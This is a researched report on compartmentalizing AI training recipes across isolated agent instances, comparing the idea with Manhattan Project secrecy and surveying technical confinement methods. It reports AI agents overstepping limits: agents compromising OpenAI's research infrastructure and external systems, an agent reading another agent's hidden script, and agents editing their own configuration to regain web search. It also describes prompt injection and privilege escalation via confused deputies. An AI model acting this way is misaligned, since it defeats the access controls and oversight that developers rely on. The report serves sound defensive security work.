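# Dividing AI research among agents so that none sees the complete training recipe

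## Training recipes, AI research agents and the reason for dividing the work

A training recipe is the full set of choices that produces an AI model, including the text it learns from and the software that runs the training. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic spend years and billions of dollars looking for better recipes, and they keep much of what they find secret because a rival who has the recipe can skip the search. Until recently only people knew these secrets, but AI agents now do part of the research. An agent is a language model that works through a task by reading files, writing code and running experiments. An agent has to read some of a recipe to improve it. One proposed protection is to divide the research among many isolated agents so that none sees the complete recipe, much as the wartime atomic bomb project divided its production among separate plants.

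### The parts of a recipe

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, which begin as random values. Training adjusts them step by step until the model predicts text well, and the recipe settles how that happens. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, give examples for most of its parts:

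- Data: the text the model learns from, and how developers clean it. A team might remove duplicate pages from a web crawl before training.
- Architecture: the form of the network. A "mixture of experts" sends each piece of text through only a few of the network's sub-networks, which saves computation.
- Optimizer: the rule that turns the model's errors into changes to its weights. Adam, a common one, adapts the size of the change for each weight separately.
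- Settings: numbers that the team fixes in advance, such as a cap on how large any single update may be.
- Schedule: what changes in the course of the run. Many teams raise the learning rate (the size of each step) at the start and lower it towards the end.
- Post-training: what happens once the model can predict text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers and further training pushes it towards the answers they prefer.
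- Systems: the software that spreads the work over thousands of chips. One trick discards intermediate results and computes them again later, because memory is scarcer than arithmetic.

These examples are all public. A company's own recipe combines many such published methods with a smaller number of unpublished ones, and includes the exact settings that make them work together.

### Algorithmic insights and compute multipliers

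The unpublished methods are algorithmic insights, meaning techniques or know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. Knowing that a promising idea fails can also count as an insight, since it saves a rival from trying it. A single insight may take up only one line of a recipe, which can contain hundreds of choices.

A compute multiplier measures the value of an insight as the factor by which it cuts the computation needed to reach a given performance. If the old method needs $C_{old}$ and the new one needs $C_{new}$, the multiplier is $C_{old}/C_{new}$, so a technique that halves the computation has a multiplier of 2. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, for language models released between 2012 and 2023, the computation needed for a fixed performance halved about every eight months. That is a factor of $2^{12/8} \approx 2.8$ a year, which they round to threefold. The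 computation that developers put into frontier training runs grew about fivefold a year, so better methods contributed somewhat less than bigger clusters did.

Stealing an insight with a multiplier of three substitutes for having three times as many chips. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that American secrets could be worth 10 to 100 times more computation to a Chinese developer. By comparison, he guessed that export controls on chips raised that developer's costs perhaps threefold. His estimate for the secrets is a forecast that extrapolates the yearly trend and assumes that American companies would otherwise stay years ahead.

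RAND's example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models rivalled American ones on several benchmarks while reportedly using about a tenth of the computation and budget. The example is weaker than it looks because the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported covered only the final training run, not the research before it. Analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

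A stolen recipe is also useless to a thief who lacks the chips, data and engineers to train a model with it, whereas a thief can run the weights of a finished model at once. But the recipe stays useful for longer than the weights, because the thief can apply it to every later model.

### Why insights are harder to guard than weights

A company can keep all copies of a model's weights on guarded servers, and the file is so large that it is hard to smuggle out. Insights are harder to contain because they are spread across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

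According to the paper, how exposed an insight is depends on its size and complexity, how many people need it for their work, where it is kept, and whether outsiders can infer it from the finished product. A complete training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, too many to repeat from memory, but the single idea that makes it good may fit in two sentences. The paper reports no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Workshop participants said that something as important as the attention mechanism, the core of almost all current language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

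These are the judgements of 20 experts, most of them from security. The study lists one participant under AI research expertise, so it is good evidence on how secrets leak but weaker evidence on what happens to AI research when a company restricts who can see each part of it.

Aschenbrenner still thought companies could protect these secrets. Thousands of people had access to the most important ones when he wrote, but he estimated, without counting AI agents, that only dozens of people at a given company needed the key implementation details of any one breakthrough. A company could vet those people, separate them and monitor them. Quantitative trading firms already keep secrets that someone could give away in an hour's conversation.

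### What an agent instance can see

An agent instance is one running copy of an AI model with its own context, tools and permissions. A developer can start thousands of instances with identical weights and give each a different task. The context window is the limited amount of text the model can take into account at one time, made up of its instructions, the files it has opened, the output of the commands it has run and its own earlier steps. When the instance ends, its context is lost unless the instance or the surrounding software saves a copy. Permissions determine which folders the instance may open, which commands it may run and which networks or other agents it may reach.

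An instance that has opened two files but has permission to open ten thousand could leak any of the ten thousand, so considering only its context understates the danger. The risk depends on the instance's view, which is everything it can read while it works, including files, messages, results and memory. A compartment is a bounded set of information that only named people or instances may access. Confining an instance to a compartment means setting its permissions so that its view stays inside the compartment.

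Agents are easier to confine than people in one respect, because an instance can start with no memory of earlier work and be shut down when its task ends, while a researcher who changes teams still knows the old team's secrets. But if a company has trained the model on its own internal code, every instance has some of that code in its weights, regardless of its permissions.

### How much research agents now do

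The figures come from the companies themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. The share was below 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and Anthropic derived it from internal records such as Slack messages, using a scale from the research nonprofit Epoch AI. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that in August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's main internal platform. That number covers engineering as well as research, and many of those agents presumably never handle anything secret.

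OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, as of mid-August, agents put in 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in the company's research organisation. Before June, the agents' total was below the human one. The median researcher (OpenAI includes managers and infrastructure staff in the term) now uses more than $600 of computation a day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the 3.1 figure measures work handed over to agents, not the share of researchers replaced, and people still decide what needs doing. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

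Even allowing for considerable exaggeration by companies advertising their own products, many AI agents now read training recipes, in addition to the dozens of people Aschenbrenner described.

### Who might take a recipe through an agent

An outsider might compromise one instance, even without breaking into a server, by planting instructions in a web page or code file that the agent will read. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite CamoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability that let attackers use this method to extract source code and passwords from private repositories through GitHub's coding assistant.

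The outsider might also target the logs. Mint reports that at Anthropic, one monitor checks every agent action before it takes effect, and another system reads the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. Such systems are valuable for safety, but they need access to the activity of every agent they monitor. Dividing the research among instances achieves little if a single store holds all their transcripts.

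An insider might obtain another team's technique by asking the company's coding assistant for help. Suppose an employee on the data team has no access to the training code, but the assistant does. The employee asks for help with a script, and the assistant's suggestion contains the other team's technique. RAND describes this as a way around access controls, since the assistant has wider permissions than any of its users. An employee could also learn the technique this way by accident.

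An agent might act outside its instructions. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI shut down the service in which it ran training environments after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It brought the service back with heavy restrictions. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI's models had also hacked the external systems of the startup Hugging Face. Neither account describes the theft of a recipe, but an agent that breaks out of its environment can see more than it was meant to, so keeping the recipe divided depends on controls that the agent cannot alter.

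Copies of one model share vulnerabilities in a way that human staff do not. RAND expects strict compartments to make an attacker's costs grow with the number of compartments, because each needs a separate operation against separate people and systems. But an injected instruction that works on one instance will probably work on the next, and a hidden trigger planted in the model's training data would be present in all of them. Against such attacks, dividing work among agents likely gives less protection than dividing it among people.

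### What the proposal says

If $R$ is the set of parts that make up the recipe and $V_i$ is the set of parts that instance $i$ can see, the proposal is that $R \not\subseteq V_i$ for every $i$, meaning that no instance sees the whole recipe. RAND already states a similar rule for staff, that no insider should have access to the complete set of insights, and makes compartmentalization the central principle of its graded security levels. The proposal extends this rule to agent instances.

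The condition that no instance sees the complete recipe is weak if taken literally. A company could meet it by hiding only one unimportant setting from each instance. It also doesn't limit what two instances could piece together by pooling what they see. A useful version would limit how much of the recipe's value any one instance can see, and specify how many instances' views an attacker would have to capture to rebuild the rest.

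Limiting who may use the agents is different from limiting what each agent can see. A company could reserve its agents for twenty trusted researchers and still let every instance read the entire code repository, so that one successful prompt injection could expose the whole recipe. It could instead open its agents to all staff and confine each instance to a compartment. Most companies would presumably want both restrictions, but only limiting what each instance can see protects against a trusted user's agent going wrong. Giving agents small tasks, as developers already do, is not enough, because an agent with a small task can still see a great deal.

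How well the proposal works depends on two quantities. The first is how much of the recipe's advantage division hides. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full recipe gives a compute multiplier of 12 over public methods and the part one instance can see gives a multiplier of 3. A thief who captures that instance still needs four times as much compute as the owner to reach the same result. If the visible part gives a multiplier of 10, the thief needs only a fifth more compute than the owner, and dividing the work has protected very little.

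The other is how much someone has to see to integrate the work. In one of RAND's hypothetical cases, a data researcher has to decide which data to collect next, and the answer depends on another team's training method. That team can send her a sanitized summary, which answers her question without revealing the technique. Often this will be enough. But RAND concedes that keeping people inside a single compartment is especially hard in AI research, where researchers often need to combine insights from several domains. OpenAI describes progress as depending on all the steps going right together, so a failure at any one can hold up the rest. Somebody also has to check the work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which gives the company a reason to have agents do the reviewing as well. If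 whoever joins the parts and checks the result must read all of them, they will see the complete recipe, and a thief would target them first.

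## How the Manhattan Project divided production, and where it did not

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). Most of them did not know what they were making. Writers on AI security often use the project as a model for keeping a technology secret. But it ran its factories and its main research laboratory under very different rules, and the proposal to divide AI research has more in common with the laboratory.

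### Three sites and one rule

A bomb needed a few kilograms of a material that could sustain an explosive chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that split others. Both uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, and plutonium, which hardly exists in nature, worked. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235 from the much more common uranium-238. Reactors at Hanford, Washington, turned uranium into plutonium. Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed and built the weapons. In *The Los Alamos Primer*, Serber (1992) describes this division of work as one between accumulating the metals and constructing the bombs.

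Secrecy influenced where the project built its plants. A speaker in the oral history collection Voices of the Manhattan Project recalls that the reactors moved to Washington State because traces of radioactivity from a Tennessee site would have reached Knoxville and revealed the work.

This division was fairly easy to make because the sites were mostly shipping metal. The interface, meaning the agreed form in which one compartment passes results to another, could be a shipment of a stated weight and purity. The bomb designers did not need to know how Oak Ridge had purified the uranium, and Oak Ridge did not need to know how the bomb worked.

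Leslie Groves, the Army general in charge from September 1942, wanted the same separation between individuals. In the foreword to his memoir *Now It Can Be Told*, excerpted in Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his* (2025), he wrote that each member understood "his part in our total effort — that, and nothing more." Later in the book he stated the rule that each man should know everything he needed to do his job and nothing else. Groves was therefore also promising people the information their work required, and most of the disputes described below concern whether they got it.

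According to the Nuclear Museum, workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. Groves also worried about what an enemy could piece together from harmless-looking fragments of information. In another passage of his memoir, reproduced in Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source of* (2025), he says he tried to keep even minor references to the work out of any publication that a scientifically trained enemy might read.

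Secrecy in the Manhattan Project depended on the staff's motives as well as on compartments. According to the security volume of the Manhattan District History, the Army's internal record, staff kept secrets mainly out of patriotism and loyalty to the men fighting. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* summarises the volume.

### What a calutron operator knew

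The clearest case of successful division was the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, which separated uranium with machines called calutrons. A calutron turned a uranium compound into a beam of charged particles and bent it with a magnet. The lighter uranium-235 followed a slightly tighter curve than uranium-238, so the two landed in different collectors. The beam drifted, so someone had to keep correcting it.

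Many of the operators were young women from the surrounding area, some just out of high school. Each sat on a stool in front of a panel of meters and knobs, and when a needle moved out of its range, she turned a knob to bring it back. Former operators have recalled that they knew which way to turn the knobs and when to call for help, but that nobody told them they were handling uranium or what it was for.

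The calutron operators seem to have been very good at their work. Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer who ran the project's day-to-day administration under Groves, recalled in his memoir that they were getting more out of the machines than the physicists working for Ernest Lawrence, the calutron's inventor. Nichols proposed a production race, and Lawrence's side lost. He thought this was because the physicists could not resist investigating the cause of every small fluctuation, while the operators simply corrected it and carried on. His account deserves some discount because he had set up the contest himself, but it is plausible, since investigating why a procedure works takes time even when it already works.

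Lawrence's physicists had to spend a long time investigating fluctuations before anyone could produce a procedure that reduced the job to keeping each dial on a panel within a marked safe range.

### Why Los Alamos was different

Los Alamos had no such procedure. In *Manhattan*, the Army's official history, Jones (1985) describes physicists, chemists, metallurgists, engineers and military experts coming together there in early 1943 to devise a weapon that nobody had built before. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, insisted on weekly colloquia where the scientists discussed the work of all its divisions. According to the Nuclear Museum, he argued that these exchanges were essential to solving difficult problems.

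New arrivals heard about the whole problem almost at once. The physicist Richard Feynman joined just after finishing his graduate degree. In his 1975 talk *Los Alamos From Below*, he recalled Robert Serber explaining everything the theorists had worked out about the bomb so far.

One reason for openness was that scientists needed others to criticize their ideas. Feynman recalled that Hans Bethe, the head of the theoretical division, came to his office to argue because the other senior people were away and he needed someone to challenge his ideas. Another reason was that the person able to solve a problem might not be working on it. Before Los Alamos opened, Feynman's group at Princeton sent him to Chicago to learn what each team there was doing. One team described a problem it had worked on for three months. Feynman asked why they didn't try it another way, and half an hour later they had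 the answer. A need-to-know list would have excluded him because he was a visiting student.

Groves tolerated fairly open discussion among the scientists at Los Alamos and compensated by isolating them from the rest of the country. Staff lived on the site with their families, and censors read their mail. The openness extended mainly to senior scientists, and some of the technical staff knew as little as a calutron operator. AI Frontiers describes the working groups at Los Alamos as separated from one another, but that description fits Oak Ridge much better.

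### The water at Oak Ridge

The best-known example of compartmentalization causing problems comes from Feynman's talk. He was recalling events from thirty years earlier and liked a good story, so the account may be embellished.

Oak Ridge kept mismeasuring how much uranium-235 its samples contained, although Los Alamos had sent instructions. The physicist Emilio Segrè said he would have to go and look. The Army objected that its policy was to keep Los Alamos's information in one place, but eventually let him go. Walking through the plant, he saw workers wheeling a large tank of uranium dissolved in water and asked whether they meant to handle the purified uranium the same way. When they said they did, he asked whether it wouldn't explode.

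The Army had considered this and concluded that there was no danger, because it knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed and knew that the plant would never hold that much. It did not know that water slows neutrons and that slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily. According to Feynman, a hundredth of the amount needed for a bomb was enough, in water, to start a reaction whose radiation could kill the people nearby.

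Nobody at Oak Ridge could have asked for the missing fact, because nobody there had reason to suspect it existed. People at Los Alamos knew it but didn't know how the plant stored its solutions. Segrè, who had come for another reason, noticed the danger because he knew both.

Oppenheimer then had two groups calculate safe quantities, and Feynman went to Oak Ridge with the results. He found the situation worse than Segrè had reported, because Segrè had seen a large lot of boxes in one room but missed another lot on the other side of the wall. Neutrons pass through walls, so the material in two adjacent rooms could be dangerous even if each room was safe on its own.

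A colonel wanted Feynman to tell the plant's staff what to do without explaining how neutrons behave. This sanitized summary would have been quite good, since the staff only had to add cadmium to the solutions to absorb neutrons and keep the boxes apart. Feynman refused, saying that people could not follow rules safely unless they understood the reasons, and that Los Alamos would take no responsibility otherwise. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. The staff then set up groups to do their own calculations, and engineers began redesigning the plant. A list of rules would have covered the existing plant, but the people designing the next one had to judge layouts that Feynman had never seen.

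Edward Teller, another Los Alamos physicist, provides some independent support for the general picture. In a passage quoted in Isegoria's *He very often managed to ignore complexity*, he recalled that one of his jobs was to check the safety of the gas diffusion plant, where contamination with water might solidify the uranium gas and set off an unwanted reaction. So the project learned to send people across the boundary without removing it. Feynman's listeners learned some neutron physics that was elementary at Los Alamos, but nothing in his account suggests that they learned how to design a bomb.

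### The computing group

Feynman also describes a group that used IBM punched-card machines to calculate how much energy the bomb would release. The Army had picked the operators, many of them straight from high school, for their engineering ability, and told them nothing about the purpose of the work. They punched in numbers they did not understand and finished three problems in nine months.

Feynman took over the group, and Oppenheimer got permission from security for him to lecture the operators on what they were doing. By Feynman's account, they then worked nights without supervision, improved the scheme and invented several of the programs. They finished nine problems in the next three months, up from one every three months before.

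The lecture was only one of several changes that could explain the improvement. The group's previous head had become absorbed in playing with the machines and had stopped supervising anyone, so the operators got a functioning manager along with an explanation of their work. They also began running two or three problems at once, with cards of different colours moving through the machines out of step. If that alone tripled the output, everything else accounts for only a factor of three. But the operators may have helped to think of this method because they now understood the work.

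The way the operators handled machine errors is better evidence. Previously, they had to go back and repeat the run. Then they noticed that a wrong number affected only its neighbours in the next cycle, and those neighbours' neighbours in the cycle after that. So they ran a small deck of about ten cards around the error, caught up with the full deck of fifty and replaced the damaged part. Someone who knew only which machine to feed next probably would not have thought of this.

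Division had worked well earlier in the same calculations. Before the IBM machines arrived, the scientists tested the procedure with a room of women at hand calculators. One only added, another only multiplied, another only cubed, and they passed cards from desk to desk. This was much faster than having each person do every step, and it matched the speed predicted for the IBM machines. None of the women needed to know about the bomb, because Feynman's colleagues had already worked out the steps.

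### Szilard's complaint and Groves's answer

Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped start the American uranium work, thought the compartments had done much more damage than this. He made his case in *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (Szilard, 1944), his notes for a meeting with Vannevar Bush, who oversaw wartime research. The notes were written at the time, unlike Feynman's talk, but they are a list of grievances by someone who was losing an argument.

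Szilard's most serious charge was that, from autumn 1940, the authorities restricted discussion between groups working on uranium, and that this delayed the idea of the bomb itself. At Columbia University, he and Enrico Fermi studied how uranium splits, while Harold Urey worked on separating its isotopes. Szilard's group had made the relevant measurements but had too little contact with Urey's to see that separated uranium-235 would make a bomb of small weight. The British government pointed this out in mid-1941, and Szilard credited British physicists' freedom to discuss both subjects.

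The dates make Szilard's complaint about the American restrictions less convincing. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls made the key British calculation in Birmingham in March 1940, months before those restrictions began. The Americans could have made it that spring too but didn't, though the restrictions may well explain why they kept missing it for another year.

Szilard's argument about what the Chicago scientists called the question-answer game was probably stronger. The chemical company du Pont was building the Hanford reactors from a Chicago design and would send Chicago isolated questions, such as what distance between reactors was safe. The scientists were asked only about safety, so they made the most pessimistic assumptions they could and answered ten miles. The site then needed a great deal of road and railway. Nobody had made an error, but the question left out time and materials,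 so the scientists didn't consider them. Szilard wrote that they would have given a very different answer if du Pont had asked them to balance safety against both.

Problems could also go unsolved because one organisation assumed the other was handling them. Hanford's uranium needed about 50,000 aluminium cans to keep out the cooling water. Chicago stopped working on the cans because it believed du Pont was handling them, and had to start again at the end of 1943, when it turned out that du Pont had not solved the problem. This was as much a failure of management as of secrecy. The same is true of many of Szilard's other complaints, which are about who had the authority to decide.

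He also claimed that freer discussion would have produced better ways of separating uranium, but admitted that it was impossible to say which. His forecasts do not inspire much confidence either, since the Hanford reactors and the gas diffusion plant both worked. He had given the reactors hardly better than even odds of running for a reasonable period, and doubted that the plant's chances were even that good.

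Groves disagreed, arguing in his memoir that compartments made the project more efficient as well as more secure because they kept people on their own jobs. He had also told everyone on the project to telephone him directly, bypassing their superiors, if they saw anything that might delay it by even a day. This must have helped with delays that people could recognise, but a worker who didn't know about slow neutrons would not have recognised a problem involving them. Groves also played down the scientists' superior knowledge, remarking in Voices of the Manhattan Project's *General Leslie Groves's Interview* that "they didn't know either" at the start.

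Groves and Szilard were not neutral judges of each other. *Leo Szilard*, from the US Department of Energy's Office of Scientific and Technical Information, records that in 1943 security officers who had found nothing against Szilard recommended ending their surveillance of him, but Groves told them to continue.

An episode at Hanford partly supports each of them. The first reactor started up late on September 26, 1944. The B Reactor Museum Association's *B Reactor 60th Anniversary keynote address* recounts that operators raised its power the next morning and the reaction unexpectedly began to die away. The cause was xenon, a product of the reaction that absorbs neutrons. Physicists who understood the whole reactor had to work this out, which supports Szilard. But the cure was to load more uranium, and there was room for it only because du Pont had built about 500 more channels than the Chicago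 design called for, the kind of expensive caution Szilard's memo had attacked.

The project produced a bomb in under three years, so compartments did not cripple it. They may have delayed it, but nobody ran a second project without them to show by how much.

### What the spies saw

The District History records more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorised people, and about 100 cases of suspected espionage. Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk. In 1943 investigators traced mentions of uranium-235 in several Southern clergymen's sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college. Compartments probably helped most against careless talk, because someone who knew only one small part of the work could not give much away, though the History's figures cannot prove this.

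The authorities believed that they had stopped the spies as well. Aftergood (2014) quotes a claim in the History that prompt action had kept "any substantial amount of Project information" from being passed. He dates the text to 1944, while Batvinis (2014), in *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says*, dates the Army's secret security report to December 1945. The claim was wrong by either date, because Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in Bethe's division, had been giving the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, an American physicist who was still a teenager when he arrived, had independently been doing the same.

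Both men worked at Los Alamos, where the parts came together. The evidence is too thin to conclude that the divided plants kept their secrets and the open laboratory lost them. Soviet intelligence had good reason to want Los Alamos most, however the laboratory was run. Fuchs worked on the theory of implosion, the method of squeezing the plutonium until it explodes, so he would have known the central secret even under quite strict compartments. Before that he had worked on gas diffusion in New York, and he passed on what he learned there too. The Soviet agent George Koval worked at Oak Ridge, where his job monitoring radiation gave him access to much of the site. People who move between compartments, or who check them for safety, see more than one would expect from the plan of the compartments.

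Having two sources also helped the Soviets, because they could compare Hall's account with Fuchs's and so had less reason to fear a deception.

The vetting failed as well. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog quotes Fuchs describing how he had divided his mind into two compartments, so that he could be relaxed and friendly with people in one and rely on the other to stop him before he gave himself away. His colleagues, including Feynman, who used to borrow his car, had no idea.

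Feynman also described how the parts could come together simply for convenience. After the war, one official was deciding which Los Alamos documents to declassify. The originals were in a vault with armed guards, and he got tired of walking there, so he had every document copied and kept the copies in nine filing cabinets in his office. While waiting for him one Saturday, Feynman used a well-known mathematical constant to guess the combination, which was the same for all nine cabinets.

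### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead that American submarines carry. The government made Fogbank until 1989 and then closed the plant. About a decade later, it decided to refurbish the warheads and needed more Fogbank, but found that it no longer knew how to make the material. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the weapons agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left.

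Engineers rebuilt the process from what records there were, but the product still wasn't right. According to Los Alamos's own account, published the same year, the original raw material had contained an impurity that the finished Fogbank depended on, and modern cleaning methods removed it. The original makers had never known that the impurity mattered, so they had never recorded or controlled it.

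Secrecy made this problem harder to fix, but compartmentalization did not cause it. Gathering the original workers and all their documents in one room would not have revealed the impurity, because none of the workers knew about it. Their process had worked for years because the supplies happened not to change.

### Carrying out a process and discovering one

The operator at Y-12 and the women at the calculators followed a fixed process. Somebody else had established the steps, the inputs and the range of acceptable results, so everything they needed to know could be written down in advance. Need-to-know works well under those conditions and may even speed up the work.

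When people are trying to discover something, nobody can list the relevant facts in advance, because finding out which facts matter is part of the work. Szilard made this point about inventions, saying that nobody can tell beforehand who will make them. The problem is worse when the best choice for one part depends on the choices made for the others, because a person confined to one part then cannot tell whether a change is an improvement.

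The line between production and research does not follow job titles or sites. Oak Ridge was a factory, but it needed physics from Los Alamos as soon as enriched uranium came into contact with water. Hanford became a research problem within a day of starting up. The Fogbank engineers thought they were repeating a process but turned out to be discovering one. In each case, the original instructions depended on a condition that had changed or had never held, and the people following them were poorly placed to notice.

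An AI agent that launches an agreed training run and restarts it when a chip fails is much like the calutron operator, and could probably do its job knowing very little about the rest of the project. An agent that has to work out why the new model is worse than the old one is closer to Segrè walking through the plant. The Manhattan Project is good evidence that an organisation can hide the purpose of the work from the first kind of worker. Groves allowed an exception for the second kind, although he believed in compartmentalisation more than almost anyone.

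## How an AI training pipeline is divided among isolated agents

Groves separated people with fences, travel permits and mail censors, but a company that divides AI research among agents has to separate them with file permissions and network rules. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out a detailed plan for separating AI secrets, mainly for human staff. Some of its controls, such as nondisclosure agreements and travel restrictions, don't apply to agents. No AI developer seems to have published an equivalent plan for its own agents, though a company may well have an unpublished one. A developer could still build one from RAND's controls and the published methods for confining agents.

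### Listing the parts

Suppose a company has one unpublished technique in each of six parts of its recipe. Its data filter selects web pages worth training on. Its architecture connects the network's layers in an unusual way. Its optimizer updates the weights with the company's own rule. Its schedule changes the learning rate and the mix of text during the run. Its post-training method grades the model's answers. Its systems code spreads the work over the chips. Fixed settings belong with the part they adjust.

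Since each technique exists in several places, the inventory has to cover design notes, experiment logs and abandoned branches as well as the current code. People have to compile it by hand, and no software can detect what they left out. Anything they miss will probably stay in a shared folder that every instance can read.

### Where to cut

Dividing the pipeline by stage gives the six compartments above. Teams and code are usually divided this way already, and some stages produce a definite output to hand over. The data team, for example, can deliver cleaned text much as Oak Ridge delivered enriched uranium. But the stages of a training recipe affect one another more than the uranium plants did, and one stage may hold most of the recipe's value.

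RAND suggests that access can also be divided by separating code from documents. One instance might edit the optimizer's code while another reads the notes on why the team chose that optimizer. This offers some protection against people, since a visitor who glimpses a screen of code may not grasp the idea behind it, but a language model that can improve the code can probably explain it too. The separation therefore mainly protects information that never gets into the code, such as plans and records of what failed.

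RAND also suggests separating research prototypes from production systems. Research agents would try new ideas on small models, and production agents would manage the large training runs. This would protect future recipes better than the current one, because a thief who captured a production instance could still get the whole current recipe, while one who captured a research instance would get ideas that might not work.

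If agents are ranked by clearance, an agent at the top level can read the complete recipe. *AgentSafe* (Mao, Meng and colleagues, 2025), for example, gives each agent $v$ a level $\ell(v)$ and lets it read information of level $i$ if $\ell(v) \geq i$. Dividing the recipe requires separate compartments, with no agent able to read all of them.

The company can also hide a part's contents behind an opaque identifier. An agent working on the data filter has to train small test models, so it needs an optimizer, but it can ask for "optimizer K7" without reading K7. Engineers already handle passwords this way. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on the Kubernetes server software, keeps passwords in the programs that provide an agent's tools, so they never enter its context. Unlike a password, though, the optimizer needs improving, and an identifier can hide it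 only from agents that use it without changing it.

Hiding a name from an agent can take a lot of work. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) describes tests on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. To keep agents from recognising the game, the researchers had to remove its real name from files, the arguments of running programs, environment variables and server replies, and they do not claim that this would stop a determined agent. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), which gives each task a random alias, warns that a capable agent may still recognise a public task from what it observes. An agent could likewise guess something about K7 from how much memory it uses and how fast the test model learns.

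People have trouble with aliases too. According to *How we protect confidential information* (2026) by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, its staff use codenames for unreleased models even when both speakers know which model they mean. METR also keeps a log of slips and near-misses.

Combining pipeline stages with identifiers gives the following views. "Full" means the instance can read and change the part, "summary" means it receives descriptions of the part, and "ID" means it can include the part in a test job without reading it.

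| Instance | Data filter | Architecture | Optimizer | Schedule | Post-training | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data agent | Full | ID | ID | Summary | None | ID |
| Architecture agent | ID | Full | ID | ID | None | Summary |
| Optimizer agent | ID | ID | Full | Summary | None | ID |
| Schedule agent | Summary | ID | Summary | Full | None | ID |
| Post-training agent | Summary | ID | None | None | Full | ID |
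| Systems agent | None | Summary | Summary | None | Summary | Full |
| Assembly program | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |

The systems agent needs several summaries because it cannot spread a network over thousands of chips without knowing how large its pieces are. The assembly program is ordinary software with no language model in it. Whoever assigns the tasks would also need a row in the table, and might have to see much more than any of the six agents.

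### Confining each instance

Telling an instance not to open a file, the simplest way to keep it out, is unreliable. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, by a team that tests agents by attacking them, reports that social engineering routinely defeats both written instructions and second models acting as judges.

Hiding one agent's files does not reliably stop another agent from reading them. The first version of the system in *Forage V2* (2026) hid one agent's files before the other ran, but according to the logs, an agent still found and read the other's hidden script. The new version gives each agent a private directory, so neither agent's code is stored anywhere the other can look. The agents exchange results through a common interface.

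Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, argues that agents are easier to separate than people because software can enforce the separation. A human reviewer can break a promise not to look up an author's name, but an agent with no programmatic access to a document cannot read it, whatever its instructions. Waites's writing system gives one agent the source documents to check facts and withholds them from another that judges the argument. The system shows that agents can work usefully when they see different material, but not that the separation would survive an attack. The separation also depends on the software that encloses the agents, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents compromised the company's research infrastructure.

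An instance that cannot read the optimizer may still be able to get at it through a tool or another agent that can. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a phone app that lacks permission to see the user's location but gets it through the settings app. Security researchers call the app with the wider permissions a confused deputy.

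SEAgent, a system by Ji and colleagues, labels every agent, tool and database. A monitor outside the language model tracks where information has gone and applies a written policy to each step. For the six compartments, a policy could block anything that came from the optimizer's files before it reached a tool that writes to the data team's folder. In Ji and colleagues' tests, no attack succeeded, and the agents completed about as many tasks as they did without protection. An earlier isolation system, IsolateGPT, cut task success by up to 34%. But Ji and colleagues assume that the tools are trustworthy and that agents overstep only when an outsider's input prompts them to, so their results are weak evidence of how well SEAgent would restrain an agent that looks for restricted information on its own initiative.

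The instance also needs limits on its network access and credentials. NVIDIA recommends blocking all outgoing connections except those the task requires, using controls that the agent cannot reach. For example, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* notes that an agent might edit its own configuration to turn web search back on. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends credentials that work for a single task and then expire, so that a thief has little time to use them. This requires more engineering and causes more interruptions to log in again.

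### Passing answers between compartments

The data filter's interface might be a file of cleaned text with a page count and a breakdown by subject. The receiving program can reject anything in another format, which keeps out stray comments and file names. But agents may have questions that nobody anticipated when the format was fixed, so the compartments also need sanitized summaries. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) advises replacing raw content with a description written for a particular task and a named recipient. It warns that the plans and tool requests agents exchange can directly reveal a research strategy.

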